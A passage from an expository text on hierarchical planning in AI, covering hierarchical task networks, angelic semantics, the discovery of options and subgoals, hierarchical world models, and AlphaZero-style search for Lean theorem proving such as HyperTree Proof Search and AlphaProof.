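An option contains a policy for carrying it out. In a *hierarchical task network*, a person instead writes methods, which are ways to break a large task into smaller ones. The planner starts with these methods and a task such as "get to the airport". One method might apply when the trains are running and replace the task with "walk to the station, buy a ticket, ride to the airport". Another might apply when the traveller has enough money and replace it with "call a taxi, ride to the airport, pay the driver". The planner picks a method whose conditions hold, replaces the task with its subtasks, and repeats until only primitive actions remain. If it reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another method.

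The methods rule out nearly all possible sequences of actions. Suppose a trip has three parts, and each part can be done by either of two five-step methods. The planner then has eight plans to search, while a flat search that chooses among ten actions at each of the fifteen steps has 10^15. A person supplies the hierarchy here, as in Russell's month-long factory schedule.

The drawback is that someone has to write the methods. Shivashankar, Alford and colleagues write in *Cost-Optimal Algorithms for Planning with Procedural Control Knowledge* that the extra knowledge makes planners more expressive and better able to handle large problems, but that when the methods also have to guide the search, they put a heavy burden on whoever writes them and can be brittle or contain errors. In its usual form, such a planner can also use only the methods in its library. If no method mentions asking a neighbour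 for a lift, the planner will not propose it, even when the neighbour is about to drive to the airport.

### Judging an abstract plan before filling it in

A planner with 1,000 abstract plans saves the most work if it can identify a good one without working out the details. This requires a description of what each abstract action can achieve, which is hard to give when there are many ways to carry out the action. For example, "Go to the airport" may take half an hour or two hours, and cost ten dollars or sixty.

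Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe solved this problem with *angelic semantics*. They describe an abstract action by its *reachable set*, which contains every state the agent could reach by carrying out the action in some way. The semantics is called angelic because the agent chooses how to carry out the action, rather than an opponent, as in minimax. The traveller, for example, can choose the way to the airport that suits the rest of her plan.

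For two abstract actions in a row, the planner takes every state the first action can reach, finds the states the second can reach from each, and combines the results. According to the lecture slides *Automated Planning*, an abstract plan achieves the goal if its reachable set contains at least one goal state. The set can also contain other states, because the agent chooses which reachable state to end in.

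Suppose the traveller can get to the airport by taxi in 30 minutes for $60, or by train in 70 minutes for $10. She can then get through security in 10 minutes for $20 in the fast lane, or in 40 minutes for free in the ordinary queue. The plan "go to the airport, get through security" has four possible results: 40 minutes and $80, 70 minutes and $60, 80 minutes and $30, or 110 minutes and $10. If she has 90 minutes and $50, the plan works because taking the train and the fast lane meets both limits.

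Most abstract actions have too many possible results to list, so Marthi, Russell and Wolfe used two approximations of the set of reachable states. The *optimistic* set contains every state the agent can reach and perhaps some it can't, while the *pessimistic* set contains only states the agent can reach, though perhaps not all of them.

For the airport trip, an optimistic description could give the least time and the least money for each part separately. Travel takes at least 30 minutes and $10, and security takes at least 10 minutes and no money, so the whole plan needs at least 40 minutes and $10. No real journey achieves both minimums, because the faster options cost more. A pessimistic description could include only the train and the ordinary queue, which together take 110 minutes and $10. With a budget of $50, the optimistic description shows that the plan can't meet a time limit under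 40 minutes, and the pessimistic description shows that it can meet any limit of 110 minutes or more.

| Time limit | Optimistic set reaches the goal? | Pessimistic set reaches the goal? | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | No | No | Rejects the plan |
| 120 minutes | Yes | Yes | Accepts the plan |
| 90 minutes | Yes | No | Fills in part of the plan and tests again |

With 35 minutes, the planner can reject the plan at once because no way of carrying it out could succeed. With 120 minutes, it can accept the plan because at least one way is certain to work. With 90 minutes, it can't yet decide, so it replaces "go to the airport" with the taxi and the train, which gives two more detailed plans. The taxi alone exceeds the budget, so the planner discards that plan without considering security. The train plan could take as little as 80 minutes but is certain to be possible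 only within 110. The planner then expands security, finds that the train and the fast lane take 80 minutes and cost $30, and accepts.

Rejecting one small plan here saves little. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 abstract plans stood for 30,000 sequences, so one test could rule out 30,000 sequences at once.

Acceptance helps just as much, because if any working plan will do, the planner can drop all the alternatives as soon as it accepts one. It can then divide the accepted plan into separate problems by working backwards. It picks a goal state that the plan is sure to reach, then a state from which the last abstract action is sure to reach that goal state, and so on to the start. For the 120-minute trip, it might choose the state of being at the airport after 70 minutes with $10 spent. Getting to that state is one problem and getting from there through security is another, and solving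 the second can't invalidate the solution to the first.

As long as the descriptions are correct, the planner never rejects a plan that would work or accepts one that can't. But if the two sets are far apart, it may take a long time to decide, expanding actions until it is close to doing a flat search.

Marthi, Russell and Wolfe later added upper and lower bounds on cost, so that a planner could prove that one abstract plan had a lower cost than another before working out the details of either. They also built a version that plans while acting. Because its high-level plans were much shorter than the equivalent primitive ones, it could look much further ahead than earlier programs could with the same amount of computation.

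These guarantees cover the agent's own choices but not chance events. The traveller can choose the train but can't control whether it breaks down, so a planner would be wrong to put "the train runs on time" in the pessimistic set, as if it were guaranteed.

### When the saving is real

The oldest way to build an abstract plan is to ignore some of the conditions on each action. ABSTRIPS, a planner that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1974, ranked conditions by importance and planned with the most important ones first. Suppose a robot has to go to another room through a closed door and leave the door closed. If the planner ignores the door at first, the abstract plan has a single action, "go to the other room". At the next level, the planner includes the door and adds "open the door" before the move and "close the door" after it.

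That works because the robot can always open the door. If someone had locked the door and left the key in the far room, no sequence of detailed steps could carry out the abstract plan. The planner would have to return to the abstract level and choose another plan, perhaps through a different door.

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, named the condition under which a planner never has to abandon an abstract plan. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever the problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every abstract plan to make a working one. They also found conditions that guarantee the property and that a program can check quickly.

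The Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a hierarchy of this kind. A player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A plan for the largest disc alone takes one move. Adding the next largest makes it three, because that disc has to move out of the way and then back on top. The third largest brings the total to seven, and so on. The player can always move smaller discs out of a larger one's way, so each plan fits inside the next without changes. Knoblock's *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* describes an algorithm that automatically finds this way of splitting up the puzzle, but notes that the assumptions behind the linear result would be hard to guarantee in general.

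Richard Korf showed in 1987 that macros, which are fixed sequences of actions that a planner uses as single moves, can save an exponential amount of search. For this saving, the number of levels has to grow with the logarithm of the solution's length, as it did in the example with 64 and 256 steps. In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang point out that Korf and Knoblock both assumed a planner would never have to reconsider its abstract plan. In Bacchus and Yang's own experiments, abstraction sped up search only in hierarchies where the planner could fill in most abstract plans, and in others it sometimes slowed search.

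To explain this, they assumed that each abstract plan has B possible versions at the next level, and that the planner can fill in an abstract plan there with probability p. When p is 1, the work grows in proportion to the length of the plan, as Knoblock found. When p is below 1/B, the work also stays small, because bad plans fail almost immediately. Between these values, many plans survive for several levels before they fail, so the planner adds a lot of detail to plans it can't use. Each extra level then multiplies the work by roughly pB, on top of the work that a longer plan would need anyway. If B is 10 and p is 1/2, that is a factor of about five per level.

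Search takes little computation when p is below 1/B, but this rarely helps in practice. Bacchus and Yang found that B is usually large, and if a plan has 100 possible versions, p would have to be below 1%. A real hierarchy with unreliable abstract plans will therefore usually fall in the range where search takes a lot of computation.

Their model also suggests an order in which to plan. For a given set of probabilities, a hierarchy typically works better if plans are more likely to fail near the top than near the bottom, because early failures waste less work. For example, a traveller who may not get a visa should find out before comparing trains to the airport.

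### Subgoals that interact

All the savings so far depend on solving each stretch separately. Bacchus and Yang show that if j stretches of k steps each interact, the planner may have to redo the first every time it fails on the second, and so on for later stretches. The number of action sequences to search can then rise from j × b^k to b^(jk). In the example with ten actions and three stretches of four steps, it rises from 30,000 to 10^12, the same as without subgoals. If only two stretches interact, those two can still require searching 10^8 sequences.

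Stretches of a plan often interact because they share resources. A traveller who spends too much on a taxi in the morning may not have enough left for a hotel, so her cheapest plan for the evening depends on that earlier choice. Subgoals in puzzles can interact too. The obvious subgoals for Rubik's Cube are to put the pieces in place one after another, but Korf (1985) observed that every known method for solving even the small 2×2×2 cube has to disturb pieces that are already in place. A planner that never undid a finished subgoal would therefore get stuck.

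The downward refinement property doesn't guarantee a short plan either. Backstrom and Jonsson (1995), in *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient*, constructed a problem that works like a row of switches in pairs. All the switches start off, and the goal is to turn on both switches in the last pair. The switches in the first pair move freely. In every later pair, one switch moves only while both switches in the previous pair are off, and the other moves only while both are on.

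With two pairs, a sensible person first turns on the switch that needs the previous pair off, then the previous pair, then the remaining switch, which takes four moves. In the opposite order, she has to turn the previous pair on and then off again, which takes six moves. The detour doubles with each further pair. With ten pairs, the good order takes 20 moves and the bad one 2,046.

A hierarchical planner fixes this order at the top level, before it works out how the order will affect the detailed plan. Both orders have the downward refinement property, which means that every abstract plan leads to a solution, so no failure exposes a bad order. Backstrom and Jonsson found that two leading programs for generating hierarchies, Knoblock's and Bacchus and Yang's, could not distinguish the good order from the bad one. A planner that uses a standard rule of thumb and no hierarchy solves the same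 problem easily. Backstrom and Jonsson also proved that choosing the best order in general is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case.

### Abstract models that are wrong

A planner can evaluate an abstract plan only by using its model of the abstract actions. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives formal conditions under which that model is safe to use. A mapping translates each abstract action into a small program of lower-level actions, and each abstract fact into a statement about the detailed world. The abstraction is *sound* if the two descriptions match step by step under this mapping. The planner can then work entirely at the high level, and the resulting plan can be carried out with lower-level actions. Checking soundness also requires a formal specification of the detailed world, which an engineer may have for a piece of software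 but nobody has for road traffic.

Learned models lack such proofs. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that generate target states for themselves and plan to reach them. Most of the agents accepted whatever targets they generated, including ones that no sequence of actions could reach, and behaved erratically while pursuing them. Zhao added a second learned component that discards targets it estimates the agent can't reach, which significantly improved several kinds of planner. Like the optimistic set in angelic semantics, this component removes hopeless plans before the agent spends effort on them. But because it is learned, it can be wrong, so it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

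An option can also fail in a situation its designer didn't foresee. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors, which saves it from learning the movements itself. If a door is stuck and needs an unusual push and jiggle, the skill may fail, while a robot that controlled its movements directly might get through.

### Best plans that miss every subgoal

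A planner that considers only plans through its subgoals will miss a better plan that avoids them all. Ho and colleagues describe a camper who has to get to a bridge each morning. She could learn every tree and shortcut in the forest and eventually walk the best route. Or she could head for the river, which is hard to miss, and follow it to the bridge. The river route is much easier to learn, but she may walk further every day.

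Klissarov and colleagues point out that a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which primitive actions can always express. A planner that proves its plan optimal within a hierarchy has therefore shown only that the hierarchy allows no better plan. They think it is reasonable to risk missing the true optimum in large problems, where finding it is often infeasible anyway. Taking that risk makes little sense in a small problem that a flat search could solve exactly.

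Sutton and colleagues found a way to recover part of the loss. A planner can use its options to calculate values without committing to them when it acts. After each step, it compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again, and interrupts the option if choosing again is better. The camper who planned to walk all the way to the river and then turn towards the bridge would instead turn as soon as she could see a clear diagonal path. The interrupted plan performs at least as well as the original, and often better.

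Interrupting an option can shorten a detour, but it relies on values the planner computed with its existing options. If a shortcut begins with several steps that look bad by those values, the agent will never take the first one. To find the shortcut, it needs to explore or acquire a better set of options.

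## How machines discover abstract actions

Russell's fourth premise is that machines could find useful abstract actions for themselves. One obstacle is the number of candidates. A grid of 100 squares has 9,900 options of the simplest kind, which start on one particular square and stop on another, and there are about 400 trillion ways to choose four of them. A program therefore needs a measure of how good a set of options is, and a way to find a good set without trying every set.

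### What makes an option worth having

Klissarov and colleagues describe several ways options can help an agent besides shortening its plans. Options help it explore new places, because it commits to walking down a corridor, for example, instead of picking a random direction at every step. They also make it easier to work out which earlier decision led to a good or bad result, because there are fewer decisions to check. The agent can also reuse options on new tasks.

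An option that is good by one of these measures can be bad by another. For a courier who makes the same delivery every day, the best option for planning is one that completes the whole delivery, but that option is useless for any other address and never takes her to an unfamiliar street.

Discovering options also takes time. If a program spends 1,000 hours finding a set of options that saves half an hour on each later problem, it needs 2,000 problems to recover that time. Klissarov and colleagues consider the central question, whenever nobody supplies a hierarchy, to be whether the savings outweigh the effort of discovery, and over what period. A badly matched set of options can make an agent learn more slowly than it would with none, in which case the time spent on discovery is never recovered.

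### Why the best set is hard to find

Planning time is the easiest of these benefits to define exactly. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) measures it by how many times a planner has to sweep over all the states before its values are accurate. The paper covers two problems for options with one starting state and one end state. One is to find the fewest options that bring the number of sweeps below a given limit, and the other is to find how far a given number of options can reduce the sweeps. Both are NP-hard, even when chance plays no part.

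The proof uses set cover, the problem of covering a list of items with as few of the available sets as possible. For example, the sets {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5} together cover the numbers 1 to 5. Jinnai and colleagues turn any such problem into a map. Each number is a starting place one step from every set that contains it, and each set is two steps from the goal, so every journey from a number to the goal takes three steps. An option that jumps from a set straight to the goal shortens the journey to two steps for every number in that set. Finding the fewest options that shorten every journey is therefore the same as finding the fewest sets that cover every number, which is known to be NP-hard.

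Repeatedly adding the best remaining option doesn't work either. In a six-state example from Jinnai and colleagues, the best single option isn't part of the best pair. When the results of actions are certain, a fast algorithm can find a nearly minimal set. When chance affects the results, no fast algorithm can guarantee much better than returning every candidate option, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

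Even the approximate algorithms that Jinnai and colleagues designed take more computation than solving the original problem without options, so they are useful mainly for checking faster methods. On an 11×11 grid divided into four rooms, the optimal options started close to the doorways, which suggests starting options near doorways as a rule of thumb.

### Doorways and the graph Laplacian

A bottleneck method looks for states that act like doorways. It starts with a map of all the states and the moves between them, then calculates each state's *betweenness*, which is how often it lies on a shortest route between two others.

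In a grid of two 3×3 rooms joined by a one-square door in the middle of the wall, the 18 squares other than the door form 153 pairs. In 81 of those pairs, the squares are in different rooms and every route between them goes through the door, so the door scores 81. The squares on either side of it score 85 because some trips within a room also cross them. A corner far from the door scores about 1. The method then creates an option for reaching each top-scoring square. Each option can start anywhere in the two rooms, follows a shortest route and stops on arrival.

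In the four-room test, options based on betweenness performed almost as well as the optimal ones, especially when there were only a few. But calculating betweenness requires a complete map, which is unavailable in most real problems. Other versions estimate the bottlenecks from the states an agent visits most, or from those that often appear in successful attempts. In an open room, which has no bottleneck, the method picks squares near the middle.

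The *graph Laplacian* is a matrix that represents the same map. Each state has a row, with its number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. For a corridor of three squares, the rows are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per state, that keeps the same proportions when multiplied by the matrix. One eigenvector of this matrix is (1, 0, −1). An option that always moves to the neighbour with the higher number leads to the left end, and reversing the signs gives an option that leads to the right end.

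In the two-room grid, the smoothest useful eigenvector is positive in one room, zero at the door and negative in the other. The resulting option takes the agent from deep inside one room to deep inside the other without stopping at the door. Other eigenvectors give options that cover shorter distances. Marlos Machado and colleagues proposed this method in 2017 for agents that learn by exploring. An agent that picks a random direction at every step rarely gets through the door, while one that picks among these options goes through it often.

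### Learning from reward, variety and goals

*Option-critic*, a method from 2017, learns options without a map. A person sets the number of options, and the agent learns from reward how each one acts, when it stops and which one to choose. This should produce options suited to the task, but *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods often end up with degenerate options. Either every option stops after one step, or a single option does the whole task.

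Neither kind of collapse has to reduce the agent's reward, because the agent can already follow the best policy using only primitive actions. Jinnai and colleagues had to restrict their problem for a similar reason. If a planner can add any option, the best one is the complete solution. Training can also favour ending options early, because interrupting an option never looks worse than continuing it.

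One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each choice. If the penalty is 0.1, an agent that chooses at every step of a 100-step task loses 10, while one that uses ten-step options loses 1. This makes options longer, but it doesn't prevent the other kind of collapse, in which a single option runs for the entire task, because that agent loses only 0.1.

Other methods reward variety instead of success at a task. In one that Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed in 2018, the agent receives a random skill number at the start of each run, and a second network predicts that number from the states the agent visits. The agent's reward rises with the probability the network gives to the correct number. With four skills, a probability of 25% is chance level and earns ln(0.25/0.25) = 0, while 90% earns ln(0.9/0.25) = 1.28. Training produces skills that are easy to tell apart,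 such as walking in four directions, but they aren't necessarily useful. A kitchen robot could earn nearly the full reward by standing in a different corner for each skill, without learning to open the fridge.

In a *manager–worker* system, one network, the manager, picks a state every few steps for another network, the worker, to reach, such as a point five metres to the east. The worker's reward is minus its distance from that point, so it gets −2 when it is two metres away. The manager learns from the task reward the pair collects between goals. Training produces a worker that can reach many goals and a manager that sets them in a useful order. Each goal serves as an abstract action. Director, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in 2022, learns a model of the world from images and sets its goals in the model's hidden states, so its designers don't have to decide whether a goal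 should be a position, an object or something else.

### Abstract actions inside a sequence model

Kobayashi and colleagues at Google looked for abstract actions in a network that had learned only to predict small steps, much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. They recorded expert agents that visited coloured places in a set order while avoiding walls. The agents either moved on a grid or controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels marking where an agent was heading.

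After the network was trained, a simple classifier could identify an agent's current subgoal on the grid from the network's internal activity, and the classifier's confidence rose as the agent's behaviour gave more evidence. This makes sense because information about where an agent is heading, such as the blue square, helps the network predict the agent's next step.

Kobayashi and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second one, the *metacontroller*, to steer it by altering its activity halfway through its layers. At each step, a switch between 0 and 1 sets how much of its current instruction the metacontroller replaces with a new one. During training, the metacontroller receives the whole recording, including later steps, and learns to reproduce the recorded actions while passing on as little information as possible. The switch came to stay near 0 for long stretches and jump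 to almost 1 when the agent changed subgoals. Each instruction therefore worked like an option such as "go to blue", with a learned rule for when to stop.

The new tests required longer sequences of subgoals in unfamiliar orders, and gave a single reward, at the end of a completed sequence. An agent that chose small actions from the original network succeeded about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn anything. An agent that learned to choose among the metacontroller's instructions reached a high success rate. Every alternative Kobayashi and colleagues tried, including an earlier hierarchical method, still failed after a million attempts.

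Freezing the first network was essential. When the two networks trained together, the metacontroller usually switched once at the very start and never again, the same collapse to a single option seen in option-critic. It seems that learning to predict behaviour provided the structure and the metacontroller made it usable. But the experts were already moving from subgoal to subgoal, so the recordings already contained that structure. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because they tested the method only in such controlled settings.

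### World models that run at several speeds

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed that machines learn to predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every pixel, and plan with these predictions at several levels. Kobayashi and colleagues write that one open problem in his proposal is how to split a task into subgoals. Two papers from 2026 make progress on this problem.

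*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes HWM, a system that learns a fast model and a slow one from recordings of past behaviour. The fast model predicts the result of individual motor commands. Another network compresses a chunk of commands into a few numbers, and the slow model predicts the result of the whole chunk. Given a picture of the goal, the planner searches for a short series of chunks that should lead to it. The first state the slow model predicts becomes the subgoal for a search over motor commands. The robot executes part of this plan, looks again and replans.

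Subgoals help with tasks such as picking up a cup and putting it elsewhere. The hand first has to reach for the cup, which can make the scene look less like the picture of the goal. A flat planner, which has no subgoals, tends to get stuck when it tries to match that picture.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place a cup (real robot) | 0% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a box (real robot) | 0% | 60% |
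| Open or close a drawer (real robot) | 30% | 70% |
| Push a block to a goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Push a block to a goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Reach a place 5–8 squares away in a maze | 100% | 100% |
| Reach a place 13–16 squares away in a maze | 44% | 83% |

In the two simulated tasks, block-pushing and the maze, hierarchy made a large difference for distant goals but little or none for nearby ones, as expected from the arithmetic of subgoals. HWM also matched or beat the flat planner with as little as a third of the computation. Its failures on the real robot were mostly misjudged depth and near misses, possibly because its coarse subgoals leave out details needed to control the hand.

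HWM uses the same summary of the world at both levels. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) describes a system that learns a separate summary for each level. Higher levels have to predict further ahead, so training encourages summaries that keep what is still predictable that far ahead and drop the rest. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, the higher levels lost information about the robot's legs but kept its location. In another maze, they lost information about a distracting object that sometimes jumped to a random place.

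Planning with three levels raised the success rate in the robot maze from 18% to 73% and used less computation than a flat planner. With four levels, the success rate was 63%. The summaries became more abstract only when some parts of the scene changed much faster than others. In tasks that involved pushing or lifting objects, the parts changed at speeds that were too similar, so the higher levels discarded little information. The three-level planner also did badly at pushing a block, probably because the short recordings left it with only 58% of the flat planner's training data.

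### Subgoals from language models

A language model can propose subgoals without any experience of the task, because it was trained on text in which people describe similar experiences. SayCan, a robot system from 2022, multiplies the model's usefulness rating for each proposal by a learned estimate of the robot's chance of carrying it out. Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives "wipe the table" a rating of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a rating of 0.5. The robot isn't holding a sponge, so its chance of wiping the table is only 0.1, while its chance of finding a sponge is 0.9. The products are 0.06 for wiping the table and 0.45 for finding a sponge, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

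People chose the list of skills in SayCan, and the language model only selected from it. Klissarov and colleagues also cover systems in which a language model has more influence over what the agent learns, for example by giving feedback on its behaviour or by writing a reward function in code. The agent can then use that reward to learn a new skill. The language model still draws on human knowledge when it judges which skills are worth training.

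### Whether the hierarchy causes the gains

A hierarchical system that beats a flat one usually differs from it in other ways too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that recent hierarchical planners often also use a new kind of model, training procedure or planning method. Any of these could account for the improvement.

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the possible reasons for hierarchy's success using four tasks for a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a maze, push a large block out of its way, or push a small block to a target, with or without a maze. Manager–worker agents did well, while agents without a hierarchy made little progress.

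In the first test, an ordinary agent trained partly on the manager–worker agent's experience, which made up 30% of its training data. When it learned from rewards summed over a few steps, it matched the manager–worker agent on three tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth. If learning with abstract actions were the main advantage, the ordinary agent should still have failed.

Nachum and colleagues then replaced the hierarchy with two simple ways of exploring. One agent alternated between pursuing the task and walking to random goals. Another switched at random among five ordinary policies, following each for several steps at a time. Each method matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Most of the benefit therefore came from better exploration, which doesn't require a hierarchy.

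The agents in these experiments had no model to plan with, so the results don't undermine the savings in search that abstract actions offer a planner. Nachum and colleagues also note that they tested only certain hierarchies and tasks, and didn't measure whether skills helped on later tasks.

The world-model experiments test planning more directly, because the systems learned from existing recordings and hierarchy could not have helped them explore. Zhang and colleagues compared their planner with a version of HWM trained on the same data with the same settings. HWM did better on average than the flat planner in all four simulated environments, which suggests that splitting up a long plan helps by itself. Giving each level its own summary nearly doubled HWM's success rate in the robot maze, but made no clear difference in two of the other environments. A planner that used the top level's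 summary to judge its plans but didn't split them up succeeded only 22% of the time in the robot maze, compared with 73% for the full three-level system, so both the summaries and the splitting mattered there.

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is a small network with a slow module meant for planning and a fast one meant for details. It attracted attention in 2025 by solving 41% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles and tests what produced it. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary network of the same size reduced performance by only about five percentage points, even though the ordinary network used less computation.

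The model gained more from repeatedly feeding its answer back into itself and revising it. Allowing one revision raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies that found the two-module split was not the core reason for the model's performance. The model has no abstract actions in the sense of options, so its results provide little evidence about hierarchical planning. But they show that a network can have a hierarchical design and get most of its performance from something else.

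### How people choose subgoals

People also have to weigh the benefit of a subgoal against the planning it requires. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, give the example of someone walking from work to the post office. She rarely makes that trip, but she knows the way to a café and can easily work out the rest from there. Going through the café may take slightly longer, but it requires less planning.

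Their theory scores a set of subgoals by adding the length of the resulting route to the time spent searching for it, averaged over all the trips a person might make. The best subgoals therefore depend on how the person searches. A halfway point saves a lot of work for someone who tries every route of one step, then every route of two steps and so on, but it makes things worse for someone who wanders at random, because she might otherwise reach the goal without passing through it.

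Correa and colleagues tested the theory with 806 people and 30 networks of eight places each. Each person made 30 longer trips through one network, seeing only the connections from their current place while moving but able to view the full map between trips. They then named a place they would visit on the way from one location to another. Of the theories that derive subgoals from some purpose, the one based on this step-by-step search predicted their choices best. Betweenness, the measure used by the bottleneck methods, predicted them even better, perhaps because people use something like it as a shortcut for estimating how much planning a subgoal will save.

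The answers matched actual behaviour only loosely. When there were several shortest routes, people had taken one through their stated subgoal 75% of the time, compared with the 71% expected if they had picked a route at random. Because the experiment gave people the eight places to choose from, it shows how they pick a useful subgoal, but not how anyone came up with an action like sending an email.

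### What people still supply

The methods with working experiments behind them all used some human help.

| Method | What the program found | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck states | Which states to use as subgoals | The map, and the rule that busy states make good subgoals |
| Manager–worker agents tested by Nachum and colleagues | Which goals to set and how to reach them | Goals expressed as positions, and a new goal every ten steps |
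| Metacontroller of Kobayashi and colleagues | When an abstract action ends and how to carry it out | Recordings of experts that already pursued subgoals |
| HWM | Compressed chunks of commands, and intermediate states | The number of levels, and the length of the training segments |
| System of Zhang and colleagues | Which details each level can ignore | The number of levels, and how far ahead each one predicts |

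Programs can find useful intermediate goals, learn how to reach them and work out when to move on to the next. New world models can also learn which details a long plan doesn't need. In some settings, programs can now solve these parts of the discovery problem from raw images.

The actions they found are still very short. HWM's slow model for the real robot learned from segments of up to four seconds. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, a step at each level lasts twice as long as one at the level below. If the lowest level's steps lasted a tenth of a second, the system would need 29 more levels to reach a step of a year, and there was no sign in the robot maze that even a fourth level helped. A designer could make each level cover more time, but none of these experiments showed that a system could choose suitable time scales for itself or discover an action that lasts for months.

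Language models offer a way around part of this problem. Their training text describes actions such as booking a flight or taking a PhD, so a machine might learn abstract actions from that text instead of inventing them, much as people mostly learn them from others. It would still need to predict what those actions lead to.

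## Game-style search applied to formal proofs

A machine that learns actions such as "take a PhD" from text still has to predict what they lead to. In formal mathematics, software computes the result of each step exactly. Lean, a formal language for mathematics, has software that runs each step of a proof, shows what remains to prove and rejects any step that breaks the rules of logic. A search program can use Lean much as a chess program uses the rules of chess, so theorem proving is a natural place to try AlphaZero's methods outside games.

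### A proof as a one-player game

Someone proving a theorem in Lean starts with a list of hypotheses she can use and one *goal*, the statement she has to prove. She then enters a *tactic*, a single proof step that either closes the goal or replaces it with new goals. The proof is complete when no goals are left.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proving a theorem in Lean as a game. The state is the list of open goals with their hypotheses. A move is a tactic, which the program writes as text. Lean runs the tactic and returns either the new state or an error. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so the return from a state is minus the number of tactics still needed, and shorter proofs score higher.

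Proving a theorem in Lean involves no opponent, and Lean can save any proof state and restore it later. AlphaProof can therefore run a single search for the whole attempt without committing to a tactic. It can abandon a line of proof after thirty steps and return to the second step. A Go program, by contrast, has to stop searching to play a move, then search again after the opponent replies.

A failed proof attempt is less informative than a lost game, though. If the search runs out of time, the statement may be false, or it may have a proof that the program missed.

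### One tactic, two goals

A small proof by induction shows how this game differs from chess. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022), use the statement that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k for every natural number k. The induction tactic replaces it with two goals:

- show that n + 0 ≤ m + 0;
- assuming that n + k ≤ m + k, show that n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1.

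The first goal simplifies to n ≤ m, which is a hypothesis. The second follows by adding 1 to both sides of the assumption. A program must close both goals to prove the theorem.

The resulting search tree is an *AND-OR tree*. At each goal, the program needs only one tactic that works (OR). If a tactic creates several goals, the program has to prove all of them (AND). Lample and colleagues compare this to minimax. The program chooses its best tactic, and its success then depends on the hardest of the resulting goals, as if an opponent had picked it.

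Splitting the goals saves work for the same reason that subgoals do: the program runs two short searches instead of one long one.

As with other subgoals, the saving depends on the goals being independent. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) gives the example of proving 2 ≤ 5 through an intermediate number. This creates the goals 2 ≤ ? and ? ≤ 5, where ? is the same unknown number in both. If the program closes the first goal by choosing 7, it cannot prove the second. Provers of this type therefore keep such goals together in one state until a tactic fixes the unknown number.

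### HyperTree Proof Search

Lample and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built one of the first provers to combine an AND-OR tree with AlphaZero's loop of search and training. Their network proposes tactics and estimates the probability that the program can prove each goal. If a tactic creates two goals with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the program multiplies them to give the pair a value of 0.18. Each simulation explores all the goals a tactic creates instead of following a single path.

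Lample and colleagues had to change two parts of AlphaZero's training method to apply it to formal proofs. AlphaZero learned from random play, but a randomly initialised network would never write a valid tactic, so they first trained theirs on human-written proofs. AlphaZero also trained on the search's preferences at every position. With a similar rule, their program proved 37.5% of the identities they took from mathematics books, working in a simplified proving system. It proved 78.1% when it learned its tactics only from the shortest proofs it had found, including proofs of intermediate goals.

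The value function also helped, raising the success rate on the identities from 65.6% to 78.1%. Some of the proofs were long. One, for a formula involving tan(3x), took 117 steps, about twice the length of the lines of play that Russell credits AlphaGo with following.

The system was much weaker in Lean. On the test half of miniF2F, a collection of problems largely from school competitions, it proved 41.0% within 64 attempts per problem, compared with 36.6% for the previous best system. Lample and colleagues expected the supply of human-written statements to limit further progress. They suggested that provers would need something like self-play, probably a way to generate new theorems automatically.

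### How AlphaProof searches

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters. It takes in the text Lean displays for a proof state, and outputs suggested tactics and an estimate of how many steps remain. DeepMind first trained it on code and mathematics totaling about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text), then on about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a large library of human-written Lean proofs.

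A tactic can be any piece of text, so the search can't start from a complete list of moves as it does in Go. Even Kripner and Straka's smaller prover, which limits a tactic to 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,441, has about 10^113 possible strings, nearly all of them nonsense. AlphaProof therefore has its network generate six tactics at each new state, discards any that Lean rejects, and merges those that lead to the same state.

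The first six tactics may not include a good one, so the network generates six more if the search keeps returning to the same state. With the settings listed in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, this happens after about 2,150 visits and again after about 6,800, so the program widens its search only at states it has already explored heavily.

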